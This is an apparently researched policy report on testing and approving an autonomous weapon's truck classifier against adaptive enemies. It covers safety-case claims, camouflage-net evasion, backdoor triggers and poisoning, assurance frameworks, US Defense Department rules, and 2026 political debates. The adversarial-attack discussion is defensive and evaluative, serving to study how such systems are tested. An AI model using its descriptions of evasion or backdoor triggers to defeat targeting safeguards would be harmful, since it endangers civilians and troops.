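|---|---|---|
| Natural performance: it mislabels at most 0.1% of unaltered trucks and 1% of civilian ones | 2,995 clean random trials, about 300 of them on civilian trucks | Other regions, seasons and cameras, and any interference |
| Resistance to stated attacks: each of six listed nets defeats it at most 5% of the time | 59 clean random trials for each net, plus certified bounds for small changes | A seventh net, or a net combined with something else |
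| Effort needed for other attacks: this red team would need at least 134 hours on average to find one | 400 team-hours without a success | More skilled enemies, newer tools, and success rates that change over time |
| Integrity: only known and trusted people could have altered the model or its data | Supply-chain records, data audits and backdoor inspections | Dishonest insiders and triggers that inspectors miss |
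| Detection and fallback: the weapon holds fire when its sensors disagree or its position is doubtful | Trials with jamming, spoofing and conflicting sensor data | Attacks that leave the sensors in agreement |
| End of approval: a named officer withdraws the weapon after any listed event | A rehearsed procedure and working reports from the field | Failures that nobody sees, and weapons already in flight |

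For the classifier in the weighted sum, the argument would fail before this step. If nets on the list defeat that classifier 32% of the time, the second claim is false, no matter how well the classifier does on unaltered trucks.

Each claim partly makes up for what the others leave out. The effort claim concerns attacks missing from the list of nets, and the fallback is meant for attacks that succeed anyway. But the fallback mostly helps against false positives. When the classifier labels a military truck as civilian, the weapon holds fire, as the enemy wanted. An enemy could also trigger the fallback on purpose, so testers should count aborted strikes separately from wrong ones.

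A fallback that relies on several sensors also needs evidence that they fail independently, and ordinary trials may be misleading about this. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two cameras with different detection algorithms, each of which finds 85% of vehicles. If their misses are independent, both miss a vehicle only about 2% of the time. But a camouflage net that hides a vehicle from one camera will often hide it from the other, so the 2% figure doesn't apply to an adversarial attack.

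Confidence in the whole argument can also be lower than confidence in each claim. Three of the claims rest on 95% bounds: natural performance on all trucks, resistance to a given net, and the red team's effort. The chance that at least one of these bounds is wrong could be as high as 15%. To keep that chance at 5%, the buyer could test each of the three claims at 98.3% confidence, which raises the main trial from 2,995 clean images to 4,093. Adding the bounds needed for civilian trucks and the other five nets would raise that number further. The integrity claim has no comparable confidence level.

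### Looking for reasons to doubt it

A long argument can look stronger than it is. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges the criticism that safety cases give false assurance because adequate ones are very hard to write and review. The people who write them also usually want the system to pass.

Bloomfield and colleagues try to counter this by writing the doubts, which they call defeaters, into the argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a red team's success with a listed net. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for a claim, even though the claim might still be true. An example is the discovery that all 2,995 truck images came from 60 flights.

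The developer then has to answer each defeater with new evidence, narrow the claim or state openly that the doubt remains. Bloomfield and colleagues looked for defeaters in two workshops with outside experts and people from Britain's defence ministry and its research laboratory, Dstl. For a weapon, it would make sense to invite the red team too.

There is no agreed way to turn the remaining doubts into a number. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence as a research topic, and expect reviewers in many cases to judge whether the doubts are still significant. A precise probability for the top claim would therefore be suspect.

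### Published frameworks

Published frameworks help much more with organising such an argument than with predicting what an enemy will do. The most detailed is probably the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces its own part of the safety case. AMLAS requires that verifiers check every safety requirement at least once and that developers not see the verification data.

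AMLAS requires both performance and robustness, but its robustness requirements mostly concern flooded roads and failing sensors. It includes security requirements only if they affect safety. Hawkins and colleagues also doubt that certified bounds help much by themselves. They note that someone can know a network tolerates pixel changes below 0.06 and still know little about how it copes with rain. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians. The process calls for 34 pieces of safety evidence, which suggests how much work even one component takes.

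Dong and colleagues come closest to the weighted sum, and they do so with British defence funding and co-authors from Dstl. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into regions so small that every input in a region has the same correct label.
2. Estimate the probability Oᵢ that an input in use falls in region i.
3. Test many small random changes in each region and record the share λᵢ that the classifier gets wrong.
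4. Add up the results, weighted by how often each region occurs.

The overall failure rate is then:

λ = O₁λ₁ + O₂λ₂ + … + Oₘλₘ

On a toy problem with 62,500 regions, the method gave a failure rate of 0.49%, compared with a 1.8% error rate on the ordinary test set. Images have too many regions to check them all, so the method tests a sample. Dong and colleagues tried it on a simulated underwater inspection vehicle and on the ground robot that reads traffic signs.

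The method is more informative than ordinary accuracy because it also tests the surroundings of each input. Against an enemy, it has the same weakness as a random-sample estimate. It assumes that inputs within a region are equally likely, so a region where one input in a million fools the classifier gets a failure rate of one in a million, even though an enemy who can find that input succeeds every time. Dong and colleagues say that a safety case has to justify this assumption, which a weapon's maker would find very hard. The enemy can also change the Oᵢ by choosing when and where to move its trucks.

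Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their templates for Dstl with two uses in mind, a vehicle that carries equipment and a surveillance drone, both with only passive defences such as armour. The templates include a monitor that checks the environment and the system's health and behaviour, and a separate branch for changes after fielding. Hostile actors may require additional analysis. The templates do not cover the ethics and legality of autonomous weapons.

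Kapusta and colleagues, who work for the US Defense Department and two research organisations that support it, describe how separate reviews can miss a weakness. A cyber team looks for familiar software flaws but never tries altered sensor inputs, while a safety board checks that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Both approve the robot, although a printed patch could make it move dangerously. Combining the reviews in one shared argument should make that gap easier to notice. The framework lets each programme set its own acceptable level of performance or risk, so it wouldn't settle whether 8.1% is good enough.

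None of these publications works through how to approve a weapon for use against an enemy who adapts. The truck argument takes its structure from them, but the buyer still has to supply the attacks and the thresholds.

### Stating a claim that a laboratory can check

The Common Criteria is an international system for checking security claims about ordinary computer products. A laboratory tests each product against written requirements, and agencies in the United States may buy it for national security systems only if it is certified. In *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation*, Punit Suketu Patel (2026) draws on experience in one of these laboratories to explain where such evaluations go wrong.

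The system works best when a product's claims can be listed and checked one by one. If a maker claims that a router supports twelve encryption methods, the tester tries each and may find that only nine work. A classifier's behaviour is learned and has no such list, and people discover its failures later. Patel concludes that it is unclear what a security requirement for a classifier should specify, or how a laboratory would check it. Although Patel infers this from how the standard works, and Patel's own evaluations covered network and server products, the difficulty seems real.

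The buyer of the truck classifier wants to know that camouflage can't fool it. No laboratory can check that, but it can check that six listed nets each fool the classifier at most 5% of the time in daylight between 200 and 1,000 metres. This narrower claim leaves out most of what the buyer wanted to know, so the argument needs its other claims.

Even a list leaves gaps, because the Common Criteria tests mostly check one requirement at a time. With six nets, four kinds of light and five distances, a tester who varies one thing at a time tries 15 settings, but there are 120 combinations. Supporting a 1% limit on the failure rate for each combination would take 35,880 trials without a failure, and adding a jammer that can be on or off would double that.

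Buyers also read too much into the part of the evaluation that looks for unknown flaws. In the evaluations Patel describes, evaluators search for publicly known vulnerabilities and make some attempts to exploit them, as an attacker with limited time and ordinary equipment might. Researchers once defeated a certified PIN-entry device with a paperclip through a small hole in its case. Buyers could misread an acceptance certificate that said only "tested against attack" in the same way.

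### Separate pass conditions

A single score makes these problems worse because strength in one area can offset a fatal weakness in another. Suppose a buyer bases 80% of the score on ordinary trucks, 19% on trucks under known nets and 1% on trucks with a backdoor trigger. A classifier that correctly identifies 99.9% of ordinary trucks and 95% of netted ones, but always fails when the trigger is present, scores 98%. The 1% was the buyer's estimate of how often the trigger would appear, but an enemy that knows the trigger has every reason to paint it on every truck and can thereby make the weapon fail every time.

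Multiplying the scores doesn't solve this. Dong and colleagues suggest, as a rough concept, that reliability equals generalisability times robustness. A classifier that correctly identifies 99% of ordinary trucks and withstands 60% of attacks would then score 59%, the same as one that correctly identifies 60% of ordinary trucks and withstands 99% of attacks. The second classifier would be unfit to use anywhere near civilians.

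With separate pass conditions, each claim has its own threshold, and the weapon must meet all of them. The ordinary and the robustly trained truck classifiers both had a total failure rate of about 8%. Under separate conditions, the ordinary one fails on netting and the robust one fails on unaltered trucks, so the maker knows what to fix in each. Hawkins and colleagues similarly warn that relying too much on one measure can produce systems that meet the acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways.

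Requiring a weapon to meet every condition also means that more sound weapons fail. If a sound weapon has a 90% chance of meeting each of six conditions, and the results are independent, it meets all six only 53% of the time. To raise that to 90%, it needs a 98.3% chance on each condition, which requires bigger tests or a wider safety margin. The thresholds are also judgements about how much harm is acceptable, and they can't be derived from a formula. The buyer should set them before seeing any results, because afterwards there will be pressure to relax any threshold the weapon missed.

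A weapon that fails a condition can sometimes still be approved for restricted use. One that does badly on civilian trucks might be acceptable at sea or on a road closed to civilians, if its location check resists spoofing. A weapon with an unexplained gap in its supply-chain records is harder to approve, because restricting where it flies doesn't remove a backdoor trigger.

The buyer should also keep the measured results beside each pass mark. Punit Patel notes that a certificate reduces a laboratory's findings to a single yes, so weak evidence looks as good as strong evidence. Pan and colleagues would have any claim of reliability come with a definition of failure, the operating conditions (including any expected attacks), and the evidence. A commander who reads that the weapon passed against six nets in daylight can at least see that nobody tested it at dusk.

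The weighted sum is still useful for planning once a weapon has met the conditions. A planner can calculate F for several values of q and see how many extra weapons each would require. For a weapon that fails 5% of the time under attack and 0.1% otherwise, F is 1.1% if the enemy shapes a fifth of encounters and 4.0% if it shapes four-fifths. The planner can prepare for both cases without predicting which will occur.

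## What defence rules require

Two binding US Department of Defense documents matter most for a weapon like the one with the truck classifier: a 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons and a 2024 manual on testing. The department's guidebooks only give advice. The directive and manual require tests against an enemy who adapts, but they don't set a maximum failure rate or explain how to combine those tests with a random-sample estimate.

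### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, so it would apply to the imaginary weapon. It requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

The 2,995 clean trials couldn't satisfy that requirement on their own, because nobody took any countermeasures during them. The words "realistic and practicable" in effect limit the allowed changes, so the maker doesn't have to defeat every conceivable attack. Netting is clearly within the limit, and editing single pixels inside the camera is probably outside it unless the enemy has broken into the software. The directive doesn't list countermeasures, so each programme has to decide which ones to include, and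 an optimistic programme could include only the attacks that its weapon already withstands.

The definition of failure includes failures caused by jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyberattacks and supply chain infiltration. A weapon that destroys an inflatable decoy truck has therefore presumably failed, even if its classifier worked as designed.

The duty to minimise failures is narrower than the requirement that the weapon work as anticipated. It means reducing unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that commanders didn't intend to target, to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The duty covers striking a civilian truck but not missing a military truck hidden under a net, although that miss still counts against the broader requirement. It seems right to treat the two errors differently, but the directive doesn't define an acceptable level for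 either.

The armed services must also design AI to resist adversarial attacks and spoofing, and monitor weapons after fielding. Before a new autonomous weapon gets final approval, tests must show that its owner can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is a sensible response to the countermeasure cycle, but it sets no time limit. A repair that took a week or a month could arguably comply, though the difference mattered a great deal in the earlier model of decay and repair.

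### Which weapons need senior approval

The testing rules cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

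Under the directive, "military trucks" is a general class of target and doesn't count as a specific group. A weapon sent to attack any military truck on a road is therefore autonomous and needs both approvals. If an operator picked out one convoy first, the same weapon with the same classifier could count as semi-autonomous and need neither, even though the enemy's nets would work equally well against it.

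The boundary can also shift during a mission. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks. According to the article, some weapons can already choose targets themselves and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy keep an operator in control. If the operator's radio link were jammed, a commander would have a strong reason to want that restriction lifted, though the directive requires specific approval first.

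Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or very large attacks. When the military need is urgent, officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing.

### When a new countermeasure requires a new review

A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially enough to fall outside the earlier approval. This part of the directive best fits the countermeasure cycle because it ties approval to what the enemy is likely to do.

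But the clause applies to modified versions. If the enemy invents a new net and the owner leaves the weapon unchanged, the clause does not clearly require another review, although the weapon now faces untested conditions. The duty to monitor fielded weapons should then lead to more testing, provided that someone notices and reports the misses.

If the owner retrains the classifier to recognise trucks under the new net, both the algorithm and the expected countermeasures have changed, and officials have to decide whether the change is substantial. If they treated every such change as substantial, and each review added two months to a one-month repair, the weapon's long-run average in the earlier model would fall from 70% to 50%. But if they never did, a series of small updates could produce a very different classifier that no senior official had reviewed.

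A careful approval could avoid both problems by stating in advance which updates it covers. It might allow any retraining against new camouflage, as long as the new version passes a fixed test on civilian trucks. The directive seems to permit this, since changes within the scope of the earlier approval don't need a new review, though they still need tests to show that critical safety features haven't got worse.

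### Manual 5000.101

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to test AI in operational trials, which check a system under realistic conditions. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the truck classifier does. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The department plans to update the manual when test procedures for these methods mature.

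Directive 3000.09 still applies to the excluded systems, but the exclusion leaves testers without equally detailed procedures for, for example, a drone that learned to steer by trial and error. This gap matters more now than in 2024 because generative models have become much more capable and the Pentagon wants to use them widely.

For systems that the manual does cover, testers need an independent set of test data. It must represent operational conditions and share no examples with the training data, and developers must never see it. This should prevent them from studying the mistakes in an acceptance test and retraining the classifier until it passes.

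The independent set has to include new kinds of examples as well as ones that resemble the training data. New examples help testers find weaknesses, but they make the average failure rate hard to interpret. Suppose the truck classifier fails on 0.1% of familiar images and 20% of new ones. The overall failure rate is 2.1% if new images make up a tenth of the set, and about 10% if they make up half. The manual doesn't specify a ratio, so testers should report the two rates separately.

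Testers must also use scientific methods to evaluate a model's performance. The manual lists accuracy and robustness against adversarial inputs as examples of what to measure. The requirements are firmer for live-fire evaluation, which traditionally examines how well equipment survives enemy fire and how much damage a weapon does. For AI, it must cover data poisoning, evasion, interrogation, extraction and other "counter-AI techniques".

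Interrogation means querying a system to obtain information. Extraction is less clear, because security researchers normally use the word for stealing a model or its training data, but the manual's glossary defines it as using AI techniques to retrieve information from data, which isn't an attack. A programme that followed the glossary literally could test how well a system retrieves information instead of whether its model or training data can be stolen.

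Making these attacks compulsory is a large improvement on random trials alone. But the manual doesn't specify how strong the attacks have to be, how long testers should keep trying or what they should know about the model. A report could therefore list a weak version of a well-known attack, like the one AttackBench exposed, as an evasion test. The manual does help serious red teams by requiring that testers have access to training data and technical specifications. Test organisations also have to work towards contracts that give them the trained models.

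### No common pass mark

The directive assigns the Pentagon's research chief to oversee research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy, so the department evidently saw a need for such thresholds in 2023. But the directive itself requires only that testing reach a "sufficient standard" given the possible consequences of an unintended attack or enemy interference. The manual leaves performance figures, such as the 90% reliability the Army demanded of the Excalibur shell, to each programme's requirements.

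A single pass mark would not suit every weapon, because a failure rate that is tolerable for an interceptor over the open sea could be indefensible for a weapon used on a road full of civilian drivers. A better rule would require every programme to set separate pass conditions before testing starts, including one for performance under specified attacks. The manual already requires test strategies to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, but programmes could measure all of these in trials without an adversary.

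The rules are equally unspecific about how to combine evidence. Test organisations have to make the most of all relevant data and develop a rationale for the system's performance across the whole range of operating conditions. This is closer to an assurance argument than to a weighted sum of failure rates. If the classifier passes 2,995 random trials and is then defeated by a $50 net, the rules provide no formula for deciding the outcome, so officials have to use their judgement.

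The table compares the rules with the six claims in the earlier argument for the truck classifier.

| Claim | What the directive or manual requires | What the programme must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Natural performance | Representative test data hidden from the developer | Number of trials and highest acceptable failure rate |
| Resistance to stated attacks | Evaluation that includes evasion | Which nets to test and how often they may succeed |
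| Effort needed for other attacks | No measure of hours or cost | Size, skill and access of the red team |
| Integrity | Poisoning tests, anti-tamper measures and access to training data | How many training pictures to audit |
| Detection and fallback | Ending an attack, or asking an operator, if the weapon can't stay within its time and area limits | What to do when sensors disagree |
| End of approval | Monitoring, and a new review for substantially different versions | What counts as substantial |

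The 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems doesn't fill these gaps, because its guidance covers only developmental testing, which takes place while a system is still being built.

### Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain's nearest equivalent is JSP 936, a defence ministry directive from November 2024 on dependable AI. It covers AI across British defence, while Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. It implements ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022, one of which requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

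NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for testing a system's safety, security and robustness within well-defined uses and throughout its life. They don't include a pass mark, and member states remain responsible for testing and approving their own weapons.

The European Union's AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It requires high-risk civilian systems to have measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. European law is therefore more explicit about attacks on some civilian software than about attacks on a weapon, though it doesn't set a maximum failure rate for the civilian systems either.

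### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

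That reading fits the memorandum's emphasis, but the order still requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and agencies to test and evaluate them rigorously. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended ones. A weapon could therefore be reliable but not robust. Neither definition mentions an enemy or includes a number.

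Some parts of the order could improve testing against attacks. It gives agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, some of which may be classified, and plans a test range if money is available. The order also requires an annual review of Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in 2023, more than ten years after the first version. Annual reviews would match the pace of countermeasures much better.

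The rewrite was due by 3 September 2026. The latest dated information on its progress is from 24 July, when Just Security described it as pending. As of early December, the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version, though an unpublished update may exist. It is unclear whether the rewrite will keep the 2023 wording on adaptive adversaries.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected a week after the order in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He asked how the department would limit the risks of any revision that compressed testing. He also warned that enemies might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing American troops or local civilians. The United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after such an incident, so an enemy would have a reason to cause one.

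The random-sample estimate doesn't bound this danger, because an enemy could mark civilian trucks so that the classifier labels them military. The letter cites no case of an enemy doing this.

### Proposals in Congress

Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill on autonomous weapons on 8 June. Republicans accepted much of it into the Senate's draft of the annual defence policy act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But it would also write the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by rewriting its own directive.

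The operational test office would have to ensure that weapons work against adaptive adversaries and are robust enough to minimise failures, a requirement worded almost identically to the one in the 2023 directive. Weapons would also need to record how they selected targets, though the records of a weapon that explodes would help only if it transmitted them first. Another provision would create a central store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be especially useful against an enemy who repeats a successful trick, because without shared data several units could each dismiss a single miss as bad luck.

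The bill has progressed slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that a Senate motion to begin considering the draft failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. The House passed its own version on 22 July, by 216 votes to 212. On 18 September, POGO (2026), a government watchdog group, reported that talks to reconcile the two versions were about to start. That is the latest dated information on the bill. The talks could still change or remove the Senate's provisions on autonomous weapons.

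The administration's budget request for 2027 would cut the operational test office's funding by two-thirds, as the Arms Control Association notes, while the Senate draft would give the office a legal duty to check weapons against adaptive enemies. Congress hadn't settled the budget by 15 November, the date on a draft of the defence spending bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) prepared for its members to debate.

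The cut wouldn't directly cancel trials, because separate test organisations run them. The office sets standards, approves test plans for the programmes it oversees and judges the results. With fewer staff, it would probably miss more weak plans, such as one that includes only a single easy evasion attack. If programmes still needed its approval, they might also wait longer for it.

### Faster fielding or more testing

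The administration argues that the military must move quickly because the enemy won't wait. In October 2026, a spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force said that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of a fast-moving threat (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone efforts together. A memo of 30 November sets a target date of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate Appropriations Committee also wants the military to move faster, and criticises the "lagging pace" at which it buys new technology in the *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

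Evidence from Ukraine supports part of the case for fielding weapons sooner and fixing them in service. More trials of the Excalibur shell in 2014 couldn't have shown how it would cope with the jammers of 2023, while fixes made quickly helped keep JDAM bombs useful. When countermeasures come quickly, a buyer may gain more from faster fixes than from another year of testing before fielding. A long delay also leaves troops with older weapons, which may be worse.

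Field experience can replace testing only if the owner sees the failures and can tolerate them. An update can restore a weapon's hit rate but can't undo a strike on civilians or friendly troops. Testers can also find some weaknesses without a war. For example, branches and netting already lower the accuracy of vehicle detectors, so a red team could find that problem before the purchase at modest cost.

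The two sides are sometimes arguing about different delays. Waiting for signatures adds no evidence about the weapon, but even three days of trials on civilian trucks can add a useful amount. Officials could shorten the wait for approval and still insist on those trials. They would have more reason to accept limited testing for an update during a war than for a new weapon in peacetime, when delay does less harm.

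The right balance also depends on the weapon. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November Hegseth issued corrected guidance meant to reform the lengthy approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. Many of these weapons defend bases under an operator's supervision, so they are probably already exempt from senior review under Directive 3000.09, and weakening that review would do little to speed up their approval. Weakening it would matter much more for a weapon that hunts trucks on a public road, and the case for testing such a weapon against an enemy's tricks is also stronger.
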